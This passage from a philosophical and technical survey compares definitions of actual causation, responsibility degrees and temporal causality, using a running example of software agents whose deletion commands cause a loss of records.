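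The earlier versions have the same AC1 and AC3. Their AC2 lets the variables in the contingency take values that they did not actually have, so an investigator may ask what would have happened if the cleanup agent had never issued its command. The definition divides the model's variables into two groups, *Z* and *W*, with the candidate *X* in *Z*. Writing *w*′ for the chosen values of *W*, it requires:

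- AC2(a): (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*′] ¬φ, for some choice of *x*′ and *w*′.

On its own this would convict the cleanup agent too, because if A is 0 the loss depends on B. A further clause limits the choice. Here *z* stands for the actual values of *Z*:

- AC2(b), 2001: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*] φ, for every subset *Z*′ of *Z*.
- AC2(b), 2005: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W*′ ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*] φ, for every subset *W*′ of *W* and every subset *Z*′ of *Z*.

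Restoring the candidate cause to its actual value must also restore the outcome, even if we return any of the other variables in *Z* to their actual values too.

To test the operations agent, we put B in *W* and set it to 0. The records then survive if A is 0, as AC2(a) requires. If A is 1, they are lost whichever of the other variables we restore to their actual values, as AC2(b) requires. To test the cleanup agent, we put A in *W* and set it to 0. The records survive if B is 0, so AC2(a) holds. But they also survive if B is 1 and HB is restored to its actual value of 0, so AC2(b) fails.

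Halpern leaves the other ways of dividing the variables to the reader, but for this model two cases cover them all. The cleanup agent's command can affect the loss only through HB. If HB is in *W*, changing B makes no difference to the loss, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) cannot both hold. If HB is in *Z*, AC2(a) describes a situation in which B = 0, HB = 0 and the records survive. Returning B to 1 while keeping HB at its actual value of 0 leaves everything else unchanged, so the records still survive and AC2(b) fails.

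A case by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 change. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. In fact, the first person loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 version counts the first person's loading as a cause of death, because the death would depend on it if the second person fired and the third did not. The 2005 version also requires the loading to lead to death when only part of this contingency is imposed. If the third person does not shoot and the second still does not fire, the prisoner lives despite the loading, so the loading is not a cause. The 2015 version gives the same answer more directly, because the death does not depend on the loading whichever actual facts are held fixed.

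The 2015 version needs no AC2(b) because its contingencies contain only actual values, so returning the candidate to its actual value reproduces what happened. It is also the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both of the others. Researchers still work with all three, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies them to the diagrams engineers use to work out how component failures combine.

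### Why hold facts fixed?

Keeping HB at 0 while removing the operations agent's command describes a strange situation, in which the cleanup agent sends its command and the records are there, yet the command does not remove them. The method can therefore look contrived to get the right answer. Halpern and Pass defend it with an example about loans. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone may think it legitimate for gender to count through salary but not through prejudice. To measure the influence through salary alone, one changes gender and holds perceived reliability at its actual value.

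The operations agent's command likewise affects the loss along two paths. It removes the records, but it also prevents a loss by leaving the cleanup agent's command with nothing to remove. These effects cancel out, so the but-for test does not identify the command as a cause. Holding HB fixed blocks the second path, leaving only the effect of the first.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as PREEMPTION. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. The bank would have checked her score and rejected her if she had been a man, and it would have rejected her without looking even if her credit had been good, so the but-for test counts neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. But if we hold fixed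 the fact that she did not fail a credit check, a man in her place would have got the loan. Her gender therefore caused the rejection and her credit did not, a result that is hard to dispute.

The method goes wrong when an action creates the threat that it then removes. In Halpern's example, taken from Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the victim would not have been in danger without it. The same could happen with a cleanup agent that deletes records only when it finds a snapshot of them. The snapshot would count as a cause of the records' survival, though they were at risk only because it existed. To fix this, Halpern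 excludes contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin uses poison despite having no reason to. This requires information about what is normal, which the equations do not contain.

### Causes without causal models

Halpern and Pass keep the idea of holding facts fixed but drop the equations. Their definition needs only a set of possible states and some rule for deciding whether "if this were so, that would be so" is true. The rule may come from a causal model, or from Lewis's theory, on which such a statement is true if its second part holds in the closest states where its first part holds. A statement φ is then a cause of ψ, relative to a chosen set of statements, if:

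- AC1′: φ and ψ are both true.
- AC2′: The set contains a true statement τ such that, if φ were false and τ still true, ψ would be false.
- AC3′: No weaker statement in the set (one that φ implies but that does not imply φ) could replace φ in AC2′.

In short, φ is a but-for cause of ψ given τ. If the chosen set contains only statements of the form "these variables have these values", then in a causal model the new definition and the 2015 definition identify the same causes among candidates of that form.

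The new definition also covers other candidates, including statements about what an agent believes and statements joined by "or". In PREEMPTION it makes "at least one of the two agents deletes" a cause of the loss, because if that were false, neither agent would delete and the records would survive. Halpern and Pearl deliberately excluded disjunctive causes in 2005, reasoning that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can mean only that A caused it or that B did. But the disjunctive cause explains why there was a loss at all, while leaving open whose command brought it about.

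Halpern and Pass have to restrict the facts that one may hold fixed, because allowing every statement with "or" would make everything a cause of everything that happened. In PREEMPTION, for example, at least one of the two commands removed nothing. Suppose we take away the cleanup agent's command and hold only that statement fixed. Under the rule that Halpern and Pass use for causal models, we may keep the statement true by supposing that neither command removed anything. The records then survive, so the cleanup agent's command becomes a cause.

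Interventions and Lewis's theory can disagree about whether the loss depends on B, the cleanup agent's deletion. Suppose one nightly schedule starts both the operations agent and the cleanup agent. An intervention that prevents B leaves the schedule unchanged, so the operations agent still runs. On Lewis's theory, the closest state without B might be one in which the schedule never ran. Neither agent would then have deleted anything, so the loss would depend on B. Philosophers call this backtracking, because changing one event alters what came before it. Halpern and Pass allow backtracking where it is wanted, and an investigator can rule it out by adding the schedule to the facts held fixed.

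Halpern and Pass's definition can also differ from the 2015 one when an agent had many alternatives. For example, Bob runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. On the 2015 version, his running away is a cause of the explosion because entering the right code would have prevented it. If the chosen set excludes "or", whether it is a cause on Halpern and Pass's definition depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. That seems better for a long code he did not know. But if the code had one digit and he could have tried every digit, they think the 2015 version gives the better answer.

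### How hard is it to check?

Testing the cleanup agent meant checking sixteen contingencies. Each additional variable doubles the number, so 40 variables give about a trillion. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly their difficulty grows in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly verify a solution once given it, and in co-NP if someone can quickly verify a counterexample. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level up, where verifying a proposed solution may itself require a hard search. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

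| Version | Deciding whether *X* = *x* is a cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | After choosing a contingency one must check every subset *Z*′. A cause is always a single variable, so AC3 adds nothing |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᵖ-complete | A Σ₂ᵖ question for AC2, combined with an equally hard question for AC3 |
| Modified (2015) | D₁ᵖ-complete; NP-complete if *X* is a single variable | One computation verifies a proposed contingency (NP). AC3 adds a co-NP question |

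These results come from Halpern and the earlier work he collects. Halpern and Pearl had thought that causes were always single variables under the 2005 version too, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that this is false, which is why checking AC3 is not trivial under that version. According to *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, when every variable has just two values, as in the deletion log, checking for a cause under the original version is only NP-complete.

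The worst case may not be typical, and in PREEMPTION a contingency of one variable was enough. Under the definitions, the outcome must depend on a cause in at least one contingency. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the full search by drawing contingencies at random and scoring each candidate by how much, on average, the outcome depends on it. The scores agreed with the exact results in all ten of their checks on small models, including preemption, and the method also worked on models too large for exact search. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's true score is above zero exactly when it is an actual cause. An estimate from samples can still miss a cause that only a few contingencies reveal, and the method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened if events had gone differently.

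### Does the verdict depend on the modeller?

The main objection to all these definitions is that the modeller's choice of variables can change which events count as causes. Removing HA and HB from the PREEMPTION model leaves L = (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬S, the same equation as in OVERDETERMINATION, which the next section discusses.

| Test | Model with HA and HB | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither deletion | Neither deletion |
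| Original and updated versions | A | A, and also B |
| Modified version | A | A and B together, neither alone |

When we set A to 0 under the modified version, the only facts left to hold fixed are B = 1 and S = 0, and the records are still lost with both fixed. The cleanup agent is now a cause or part of one, even though its command removed nothing.

An unscrupulous modeller could go further and add back one variable with a different equation: HA = A ∧ ¬B, with L = (HA ∨ B) ∧ ¬S. This model and the previous one both agree with the correct one about whether the records are lost, for every combination of S, A and B. But HA is now 0 when both agents delete. If we hold HA at 0 and set B to 0, the records survive, so the cleanup agent's deletion is a cause. The operations agent's deletion is not a cause in this model.

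That model can be dismissed because it falsely implies that the operations agent's command did not remove the records when both commands went out. According to the philosopher Jenn McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, an accurate model assigns its variables values that describe what happened, and its equations imply only true claims about what would have happened otherwise. The values of each variable must exclude each other and cover all the alternatives. Different variables must represent distinct things, so that no dependence between them is merely a matter of logic or meaning.

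Requiring accuracy does not rule out the model without HA and HB, because everything it implies about the loss is true, even though it leaves something out. McDonald points out in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a theory of causation must also specify whether a cause has to show up in some suitable model or in all of them. This choice matters in PREEMPTION. If one suitable model is enough, the original and updated versions wrongly count the cleanup agent's action as a cause, because it counts as one in the smaller model. If all suitable models must agree, the modified version wrongly excludes the operations agent's action, because it does not count as a cause in the smaller model. The modified version gives the right answer about each agent considered separately if one suitable model is enough, and the original and updated versions do so if all suitable models must agree. With any other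 combination, getting the right answer requires a reason to reject the smaller model.

Halpern and Pearl reply that, to single out one action as the cause in a case of preemption, the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which action was the cause. Courts expect similar evidence. A prosecutor who says that the first of two gunmen killed the victim might show that the bullet entered from the left, where only that gunman stood. On this view, the smaller model is unsuitable for deciding between the agents because it omits such a variable. I think this reply succeeds for the deletion log, where anyone can look up how the storage system handles a second deletion.

 

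Sometimes no fact about the system settles which variables the model should include. In an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake, three switches each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights if at least two switches match. One switch is at 1 and the others are at −1, so the lamp is on, and the odd switch seems to have contributed nothing. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* gives an equivalent rule, that the lamp lights if at least one position has no switch in it. Under this description the odd switch seems to matter, because if it moved to 0, position 0 would no longer be empty. The odd switch is not a cause if the model has added variables for matching switches, but it is a cause if the added variables are for empty positions. Halpern requires that it be possible to intervene on such variables, for instance by breaking a connection. If nothing in the lamp's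 wiring corresponds to either set, the choice between them reflects how the modeller thinks about the lamp.

Adding variables can also change a verdict repeatedly. Suppose an action did not cause an outcome, and we add a switch that is in fact on, with the outcome failing only if the action is absent and the switch is off. The old relations stay the same, since the switch stays on unless someone intervenes. But the updated version allows a contingency in which the switch is off, so the action becomes a cause. Another variable can cancel the switch's effect, a third can restore it, and so on indefinitely. Halpern proves that the verdict cannot keep changing back and forth if contingencies must be at least as normal as the actual situation. Adding detail can then turn a cause into a non-cause, as HA and HB did for the cleanup agent's deletion, but never the reverse. The modified version prevents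 the change in the switch example without appealing to normality, because it does not allow a contingency in which the switch is off.

McDonald argues that causal verdicts remain partly relative even among accurate models, because a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities are open. In one example, the Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is unlocked only while the biscuits are out at the far end of the palace, so he can do only one or the other. A single variable can then have "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" as its two values, and eating the biscuits caused the plant's death. If he could have done both, that variable is not allowed and the verdict no longer follows. The same issue arises in logs of agents that make one call per step. If the backup agent spent step 0 on a search, whether the search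 caused the loss depends on whether the agent could have both searched and taken a snapshot. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a range of possibilities, but that once the range is settled, we do not get to choose what caused what.

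## Who caused the outcome when each of several actions was enough?

In OVERDETERMINATION, both delete commands take effect at step 1, and L = (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬S. Setting A ← 0 gives L = (0 ∨ 1) ∧ ¬0 = 1, and setting B ← 0 gives L = (1 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 1, so neither deletion is a cause under the but-for test. Setting S ← 1 gives L = 0, so an investigator who relied on this test would report that the loss was caused by the backup agent's failure to take a snapshot and not by either deletion.

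In PREEMPTION, one agent's command removed the records from the storage system and the other's removed nothing. Here there is no such difference, so whatever is true of one agent is true of the other. David Lewis thought common sense does not settle whether both actions are causes or neither is. According to Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, he was content to let the best overall theory decide. Stephen Yablo agreed, though he found it odd that a non-miraculous event should have no causes. Other philosophers, including James Woodward, L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, think common sense plainly counts both actions as causes.

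### Two causes or one pair

The original Halpern-Pearl definition gives the common-sense answer that both actions are causes. To test the operations agent's action, A = 1, we set B to 0 as the contingency. The loss then depends on A. With A back at 1, the records are lost whether B is 0 or 1, so A = 1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B = 1. The 2005 version gives the same result.

Under the modified version, the only cause is the pair A = 1 and B = 1, and each deletion is part of that cause. The result was the same in the PREEMPTION model without HA and HB, which has the same equation for L.

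Suppose the company's incident form has a single box for the agent whose action caused the loss. Either name is a correct entry under the original version, but neither is correct under the modified version. Andreas and Günther raise a similar worry about two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a window together. If only the two throws combined caused the damage, each child could truthfully tell a court that their own throw did not cause it.

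Halpern answers that people ordinarily use "cause" to mean what his definition calls part of a cause, so the form should ask for parts. But suppose a storage system deletes records only when two agents both request it, so that L = A ∧ B ∧ ¬S. Each request is then a but-for cause by itself, and AC3, the condition against unnecessary parts, rules out the pair. The modified version therefore counts the pair as a cause when either command was enough, but not when both were needed. Andreas and Günther call this a slight tension with common sense, but it seems more than slight.

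The better answer depends on what the form is for. An engineer who reads "the operations agent caused the loss" may conclude that blocking that agent would have saved the records. Naming the pair makes it clear that blocking one agent would not have been enough. But if the form is used to decide whose owner has to answer for the loss, it is better to say that each agent caused it, because each did everything needed to destroy the records.

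### Degrees of responsibility

Both versions treat causation as all or nothing. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) describes a measure that she and Halpern devised to grade causation by degree. The degree is 0 if the action is not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) if it is, where *k* is the size of the smallest contingency under which the outcome depends on the action.

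Suppose eleven agents vote on whether to delete the records, and six votes are enough to delete them. If all eleven vote to delete, five votes would have to change, making the count 6 to 5, before changing one more could change the outcome. So *k* = 5, and each agent has responsibility 1/6. If the original vote was 6 to 5, each of the six could have changed the outcome alone, so each has responsibility 1.

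| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Degree for each agent that voted to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 to 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |

The degrees don't have to add up to 1, and in a 6 to 5 vote they add up to 6. The modified version gives the same degrees if we divide 1 by the size of the smallest cause that includes the vote. In an 11 to 0 vote, any six votes form a cause, so there are 462 causes.

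The measure also applies to traces. Chockler considers a rule that every request must eventually receive a grant, and a run in which three grants follow one request. Removing any one grant leaves the rule satisfied, so none is a but-for cause, but each is a cause with degree 1/3. To count only the first grant as a cause, the modeller must add variables for the order of the grants, much as HA and HB do for the deletions.

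In OVERDETERMINATION each deletion has degree 1/2, because the loss depends on one command only if the other is absent. In PREEMPTION the cleanup agent has degree 0, as it should. But the operations agent also has degree 1/2 there, although its command alone removed the records, and it has degree 1 in BASE for doing the same thing. The missing snapshot has degree 1 in all three variants. Degree measures how close an action came to being decisive, and a company that treated it as a share of the guilt would blame the backup agent most.

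### Necessary members of sufficient sets

A rival tradition starts from what is enough for an outcome. Andreas and Günther (2024) credit J. L. Mackie and Richard Wright with the insight that a set of actual conditions that together suffice for an effect must contain nothing superfluous. Wright's legal test is called NESS because it defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set.

The test handles OVERDETERMINATION well. A = 1 and S = 0 are together sufficient for the loss whatever the cleanup agent does, and S = 0 alone is not, so A = 1 is a necessary member of a sufficient set. The same is true of B = 1. PREEMPTION is harder because B = 1 and S = 0 guarantee a loss there too, since the cleanup agent's command removes the records if the operations agent's command has not. Taken literally, the test therefore counts the cleanup agent as a cause.

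In 2021 Sander Beckers proposed a stricter notion, strong sufficiency. As Beckers (2026) describes it in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, the set must be enough for the outcome along a particular network of variables, with the values of other variables left unspecified. The cleanup agent's command can affect L only through HB, and B = 1 does not determine HB when HA is unspecified, so that chain fails at its first step. The operations agent's chain holds because A = 1 determines HA, and HA = 1 with S = 0 determines L.

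Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches nearly the same verdicts from a different starting point: what causal claims are for. On this account they help people communicate and learn causal models. Someone who isn't sure of every detail of a model should also take simpler models seriously, and one makes these by deleting arrows from the diagram of which variable depends on which. After a deletion, the variable at the arrow's head may take any value that the missing input could have given it. Two restrictions apply:

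- The deletion must end all influence of the one variable on the other, including influence by a roundabout route.
- The inputs that remain must still guarantee what actually happened.

An event is an actual cause if, in the original model or one of these structural simplifications, changing it might have changed the outcome.

Beckers illustrates the definition with Suzy and Billy's late preemption, and the same method works for OVERDETERMINATION. If we delete the arrow from B to L, the loss is still certain when A = 1 and S = 0, so this simplification is allowed. When A = 0 and S = 0, L may be 0 or 1, since B could have been either. The records might therefore have survived without the operations agent's command, so the command is a cause. Deleting the arrow from A to L instead shows in the same way that the cleanup agent's action is a cause.

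In PREEMPTION, deleting the arrow from HB to L makes the operations agent a cause, because L may be 0 once HA is 0. The cleanup agent is not a cause, because the loss does not depend on its command in the full model, and every permitted simplification cuts the only path from B to L.

The 2025 definition also fixes a fault in the 2021 definition. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Intuitively, her not throwing didn't cause the bottle to break, but the 2021 definition implies that it did once the modeller adds a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate. The 2025 definition doesn't have this implication.

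### The dispute over factual difference-making

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther believe that the problem of redundant causation comes from asking what would have happened without the cause. The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Factual Difference-Making* (2024), an abstract for a talk on their joint work, presents their alternative as free of this problem. An investigator starts with a description of the case that includes as many facts as possible but leaves open whether the candidate cause occurred and whether the outcome did. The investigator then adds the candidate cause and checks whether the outcome follows.

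For the operations agent in OVERDETERMINATION, the description keeps S = 0 and omits B = 1, which would guarantee the loss. Adding A = 1 yields L = 1, so the agent's deletion is a cause. By the same test, so is the cleanup agent's deletion. In PREEMPTION, the description keeps S = 0 and HB = 0. Adding A = 1 again yields L = 1, but adding B = 1 instead does not, because the cleanup agent's command cannot affect L when HB is fixed at 0.

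Andreas and Günther's factual difference-making theory may not be a real alternative to counterfactual theories. *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) proves that it is equivalent to a partly counterfactual theory, and adds a fully counterfactual one that gives the same judgements in the cases Andreas and Günther discuss. Beckers, who counts the theory as their seventh definition of causation, finds it equivalent both to the regularity theory they published in 2024 and to a version in which the investigator supposes that the candidate did not occur and requires that the outcome no longer follow. If the factual and counterfactual versions agree in every possible model, verdicts about rocks or deletions give no reason to prefer one over the other. Beckers grants that they might still differ in what they treat as fundamental, but finds no argument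 from Andreas and Günther for why that would matter.

Beckers's other objection is to the theory's verdicts, which could be right even if the theory is misclassified. Andreas and Günther let the investigator omit an unrelated fact, such as B = 1, only if it is deviant, meaning that it departs from what is normal or required. Beckers imagines a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The supervisor's job requires this readiness, so it is not deviant and the investigator may not omit it. As a result, the theory does not count the trainee's operation as a cause of the patient's survival.

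The same problem arises in the deletion log. Suppose a retention policy requires the cleanup agent to delete the records that night. B = 1 is then no longer deviant and has to stay in the description, where it and S = 0 together guarantee the loss. The operations agent therefore no longer counts as a cause in PREEMPTION, even though its command removed the records. If the policy requires both agents to delete, neither counts as a cause in OVERDETERMINATION, which is the same result the but-for test gives.

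*What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) shows that an earlier definition by Andreas and Günther can count one event as a cause of another even when no causal path connects the two. The paper attributes this to their unusual way of defining causal models.

| Test | PREEMPTION | OVERDETERMINATION |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither deletion | Neither deletion |
| Halpern-Pearl, original and updated | A | A, and also B |
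| Halpern-Pearl, modified | A | A and B together, each a part |
| NESS, read plainly | A, and also B | A, and also B |
| Strong sufficiency | A | A, and also B |
| Structural simplification | A | A, and also B |
| Factual difference-making, if both deletions are deviant | A | A, and also B |

### Agents that react to one another

In these variants the agents act without regard to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that respond to what they see. The model in the title is a standard one for several agents acting over time, each with a limited view of the situation. It includes an information state for each agent, which holds whatever the agent bases its next action on.

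Triantafyllou and colleagues' main objection to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is a variant of the bodyguard and antidote story. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. Yet the bodyguard could not have prevented the death, since the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. They argue that appealing to normality doesn't help, because excluding the abnormal case, in which the assassin poisons the protected drink, leaves no causes at all.

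The minimality condition, AC3, forbids superfluous parts in the cause. The proposed remedy extends this to the cause and the contingency taken together. The bodyguard's choice counts as a cause only in combination with the poisoning of the wine. But the poisoning alone is a but-for cause of death, so the bodyguard's choice is superfluous and no longer counts as a cause.

The full definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and divides it into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it, and to the contingency if that information would have been different.

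In OVERDETERMINATION, this makes the pair of deletions the cause, as the modified version does. In PREEMPTION, only actions can be part of a cause or contingency here, so HB can't be used, and saving the records requires changing both commands. The result then depends on a detail that has not mattered so far, which is whether the cleanup agent checks that the records exist before it acts. If it checks, its information would have been different without the first deletion, so its command moves to the contingency and the operations agent's command alone is the cause. If it deletes on a timer without checking, both commands are part of the cause, which seems wrong because the cleanup agent's command removed nothing.

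Triantafyllou and colleagues also find that the degree of responsibility creates a perverse incentive, since an agent can lower its degree by being ready to try again. An assassin who poisons the water once, and would not have tried again, has degree 1 for the death. One who would have tried again at the next step has degree 1/2, because the second attempt enlarges the contingency. They fix this by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives both assassins degree 1.

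To see how often such problems arise, they simulated a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents, and looked for the actions that had kept the agents from winning. In one set-up, with 12 agent actions per game, most games had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, at least four of which broke the extended minimality condition. Correcting for this and for actions wrongly placed in the cause changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on how they are calculated. But the minimality correction changed the ordinary Chockler-Halpern degree in only one of 250 games. These results assume complete knowledge of how every player chooses, which an investigator with a log seldom has.

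### Moves made at the same moment

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, considers systems in which all agents move simultaneously at every step. The method first finds the joint move after which the outcome became true and stayed true. It then replaces individual moves with "wait" to find the smallest subset of moves that would still have brought about the outcome. Finally, it works backwards to the earlier moves that made those moves possible or effective.

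In Karimian's example, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs one. Suzy's second throw and Billy's only throw land at the same time. This produces two causal chains, one with Suzy's moves and one with Billy's, and Karimian proves that no chain contains both final throws. If Suzy's second throw comes a step earlier, Billy's throw belongs to no chain. The same method gives two chains in OVERDETERMINATION, one for each agent's deletion, and one chain in PREEMPTION, for the operations agent's deletion.

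This is close to the reverse of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, under which a cause is the smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the outcome. For Karimian, a cause is the smallest set that would have produced it. Suppose seven of ten agents vote for deletion and six votes are needed. Karimian would count any six of the seven votes as a cause, so there are seven causes. Under the modified definition, any two of the seven are a cause, since changing two votes would have blocked the deletion, so there are 21 causes.

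### Scores for individuals and shares for groups

A measure applied to one agent at a time can miss overdetermination completely. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) scores how much one moving agent restricts another. It compares the collision-free actions left to the second agent with those it would have had if the first had moved as expected. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's collision-free actions scores 0.3.

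In one test, two agents accelerate from either side towards a stationary third agent. Together they leave it no safe action, yet each scores 0, because if either had stayed put, the other would still have blocked every option. The score is a graded version of the but-for test and has the same gap. George and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such cases call for a measure of group responsibility.

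Power indices, which economists and political scientists use to measure influence in votes and coalitions, can also be used to divide responsibility. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) use the best-known index, the Shapley value, to divide responsibility for a failed run among the states of a system. They object that the Chockler-Halpern approach looks only at the smallest contingency, so a state that can tip the outcome in a single combination of three states outranks one that can tip it in hundreds of combinations of four. The Shapley value takes every combination into account.

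For the agents in the log, the calculation supposes that they correct their behaviour one after another in random order, and it credits the agent whose correction saves the records. In OVERDETERMINATION, the records are saved if the backup agent takes a snapshot or if both deleting agents hold back. The three agents can go in six orders. The backup agent's correction is decisive in the four where it goes first or second, and in the other two the second deleting agent's correction is decisive. The backup agent's share is therefore 2/3, and each deleting agent's share is 1/6. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to 1. In the vote on deletion, each agent's share is 1/11 if the vote is 11 to 0, and each of the six agents in the majority has a share of 1/6 if it is 6 to 5.

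How hard the shares are to compute depends on what one assumes about states outside the failed run. For rules of the form "this bad state never occurs", Baier and colleagues report that the shares are quick to compute if those states help avoid the failure. If those states help cause it, the problem is complete for #P, a class of counting problems, and is therefore at least as hard as anything in NP.

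A power index has the same limitations as the test it is based on. The shares above depend only on which combinations of actions would have saved the records, and those combinations are the same in PREEMPTION. The cleanup agent, whose command removed nothing, would again bear 1/6, as much as the operations agent. An investigator can avoid this by first identifying the causes, using a definition that distinguishes the two agents, and then dividing responsibility only among those causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues do this, averaging each agent's part over all the causes and contingencies given by their chosen definition.

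## Can a cause be stated as a temporal property of the trace?

The definitions so far identify a cause as the value of one or more variables, such as A = 1. This works for a log of four entries. But engineers who check designs against temporal formulas deal with runs of hundreds of steps, and with systems meant to run forever, where a list of time-stamped values might never end. It would help them to state the cause in the same temporal language as the rule that the run violated.

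### Marking single events

A model checker is a program that tests whether a design can violate a temporal formula and, if so, produces a run that violates it. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) used the Halpern-Pearl definition to explain such runs. The paper's tool displays the run as a timing diagram and marks the causes of the failure with red dots.

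*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) restates the method as a small causal model. Each atom at each step has a variable for whether to flip its truth value. An atom at a step is a cause if some set of other flips leaves the formula false, and flipping this atom as well makes it true.

According to Chockler, the tool is part of IBM's RuleBase platform, whose users rely on it extensively. It is fast because it needs only the trace and the formula, not the design. An exact search would still be too slow for interactive use, so the tool makes one pass over the trace and marks an approximate set of causes. This set differs from the exact one only in contrived examples.

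Because the tool leaves out the design, no equation connects A to L, so flipping A in the log does not change L. If the broken rule is G ¬L, "no records are ever lost", the only dot in PREEMPTION falls on the loss itself. The dots show how the formula failed, which is the tool's purpose, but not why the records disappeared.

Dots also leave out how the marked events worked together. The PREEMPTION log breaks both of these rules:

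- G(¬A ∧ ¬B): neither agent ever deletes.
- ¬(F A ∧ F B): the two agents do not both delete.

The method marks A at step 1 and B at step 2 for both rules, even though either deletion alone would have broken the first rule and it took both to break the second. Finkbeiner and colleagues make this objection and add another about endless runs, which are written as a finite beginning followed by a loop. A mark on an event inside the loop does not show whether the event had to happen once or repeatedly. They also mention event order logic, which other researchers use to describe the order of causal events. It cannot express that an event was a cause because it came at, say, the second step.

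### Making the cause a property

In 2022 Coenen and colleagues proposed a definition on which the cause is itself a temporal property. They called it temporal causality. A property is the cause of an effect on a given run if:

- the run has both the property and the effect;
- the nearest runs without the property also lack the effect;
- no stronger property, meaning one true of fewer runs, meets the first two conditions.

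The definition divides a system's atoms into inputs, which come from outside, and outputs, which the system computes. The cause must be a property of the inputs. In the deletion log, the inputs are S, A and B, the outputs are HA, HB and L, and the effect is F L. The earlier proof showed that no formula over the log alone can identify the cause. It does not apply here because finding the cause under this definition also requires a model of the system.

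To decide which runs are nearest, one compares their inputs with the actual ones. The standard comparison is the subset ordering. List every input and step at which a run differs from the actual run. Run σ is at least as near as run ρ if everything on σ's list is also on ρ's. Writing π for the actual run and *i* for an input, this is a temporal formula about three runs at once:

G (for every input *i*: (*i*π ≠ *i*σ) → (*i*π ≠ *i*ρ))

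In PREEMPTION, a run in which only the operations agent holds back is nearer than one in which both agents hold back. It is neither nearer nor farther than a run in which the only change is a snapshot, because neither list contains the other.

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals does not allow for incomparable runs like these, and Finkbeiner and Siber show that applying it to them can count a statement as true when it should not. On Lewis's account, "if φ had been so, ψ would have been so" is true if no possible run satisfies φ, or if some run satisfies φ and every φ-run at least as near also satisfies ψ. In PREEMPTION, this makes "if there had been a snapshot or the operations agent had held back, the records would have survived" true, because the records survive in the run with a snapshot added and no nearer run satisfies the "if" part. But the records are lost in the run where the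 operations agent holds back, which is also one of the nearest runs. Finkbeiner and Siber keep Lewis's two operators, for "would" and "might", and add a version of each that gives the intended meaning when some runs are incomparable. They prove that a computer can always decide whether a trace satisfies a formula containing these operators.

### When no run is nearest

Sometimes no run without the proposed cause is nearest to the actual run. Suppose a backup agent takes a snapshot every night forever, and the proposed cause of some effect is G F S, "snapshots never stop permanently". Any run without this property has a last snapshot or no snapshots. A run whose snapshots stop after night 11 is nearer to the actual run than one whose snapshots stop after night 10, and stopping later always gives a nearer run. The 2022 definition requires all the nearest runs without the property to lack the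 effect. Since no such run is nearest, the requirement is met whatever the effect is.

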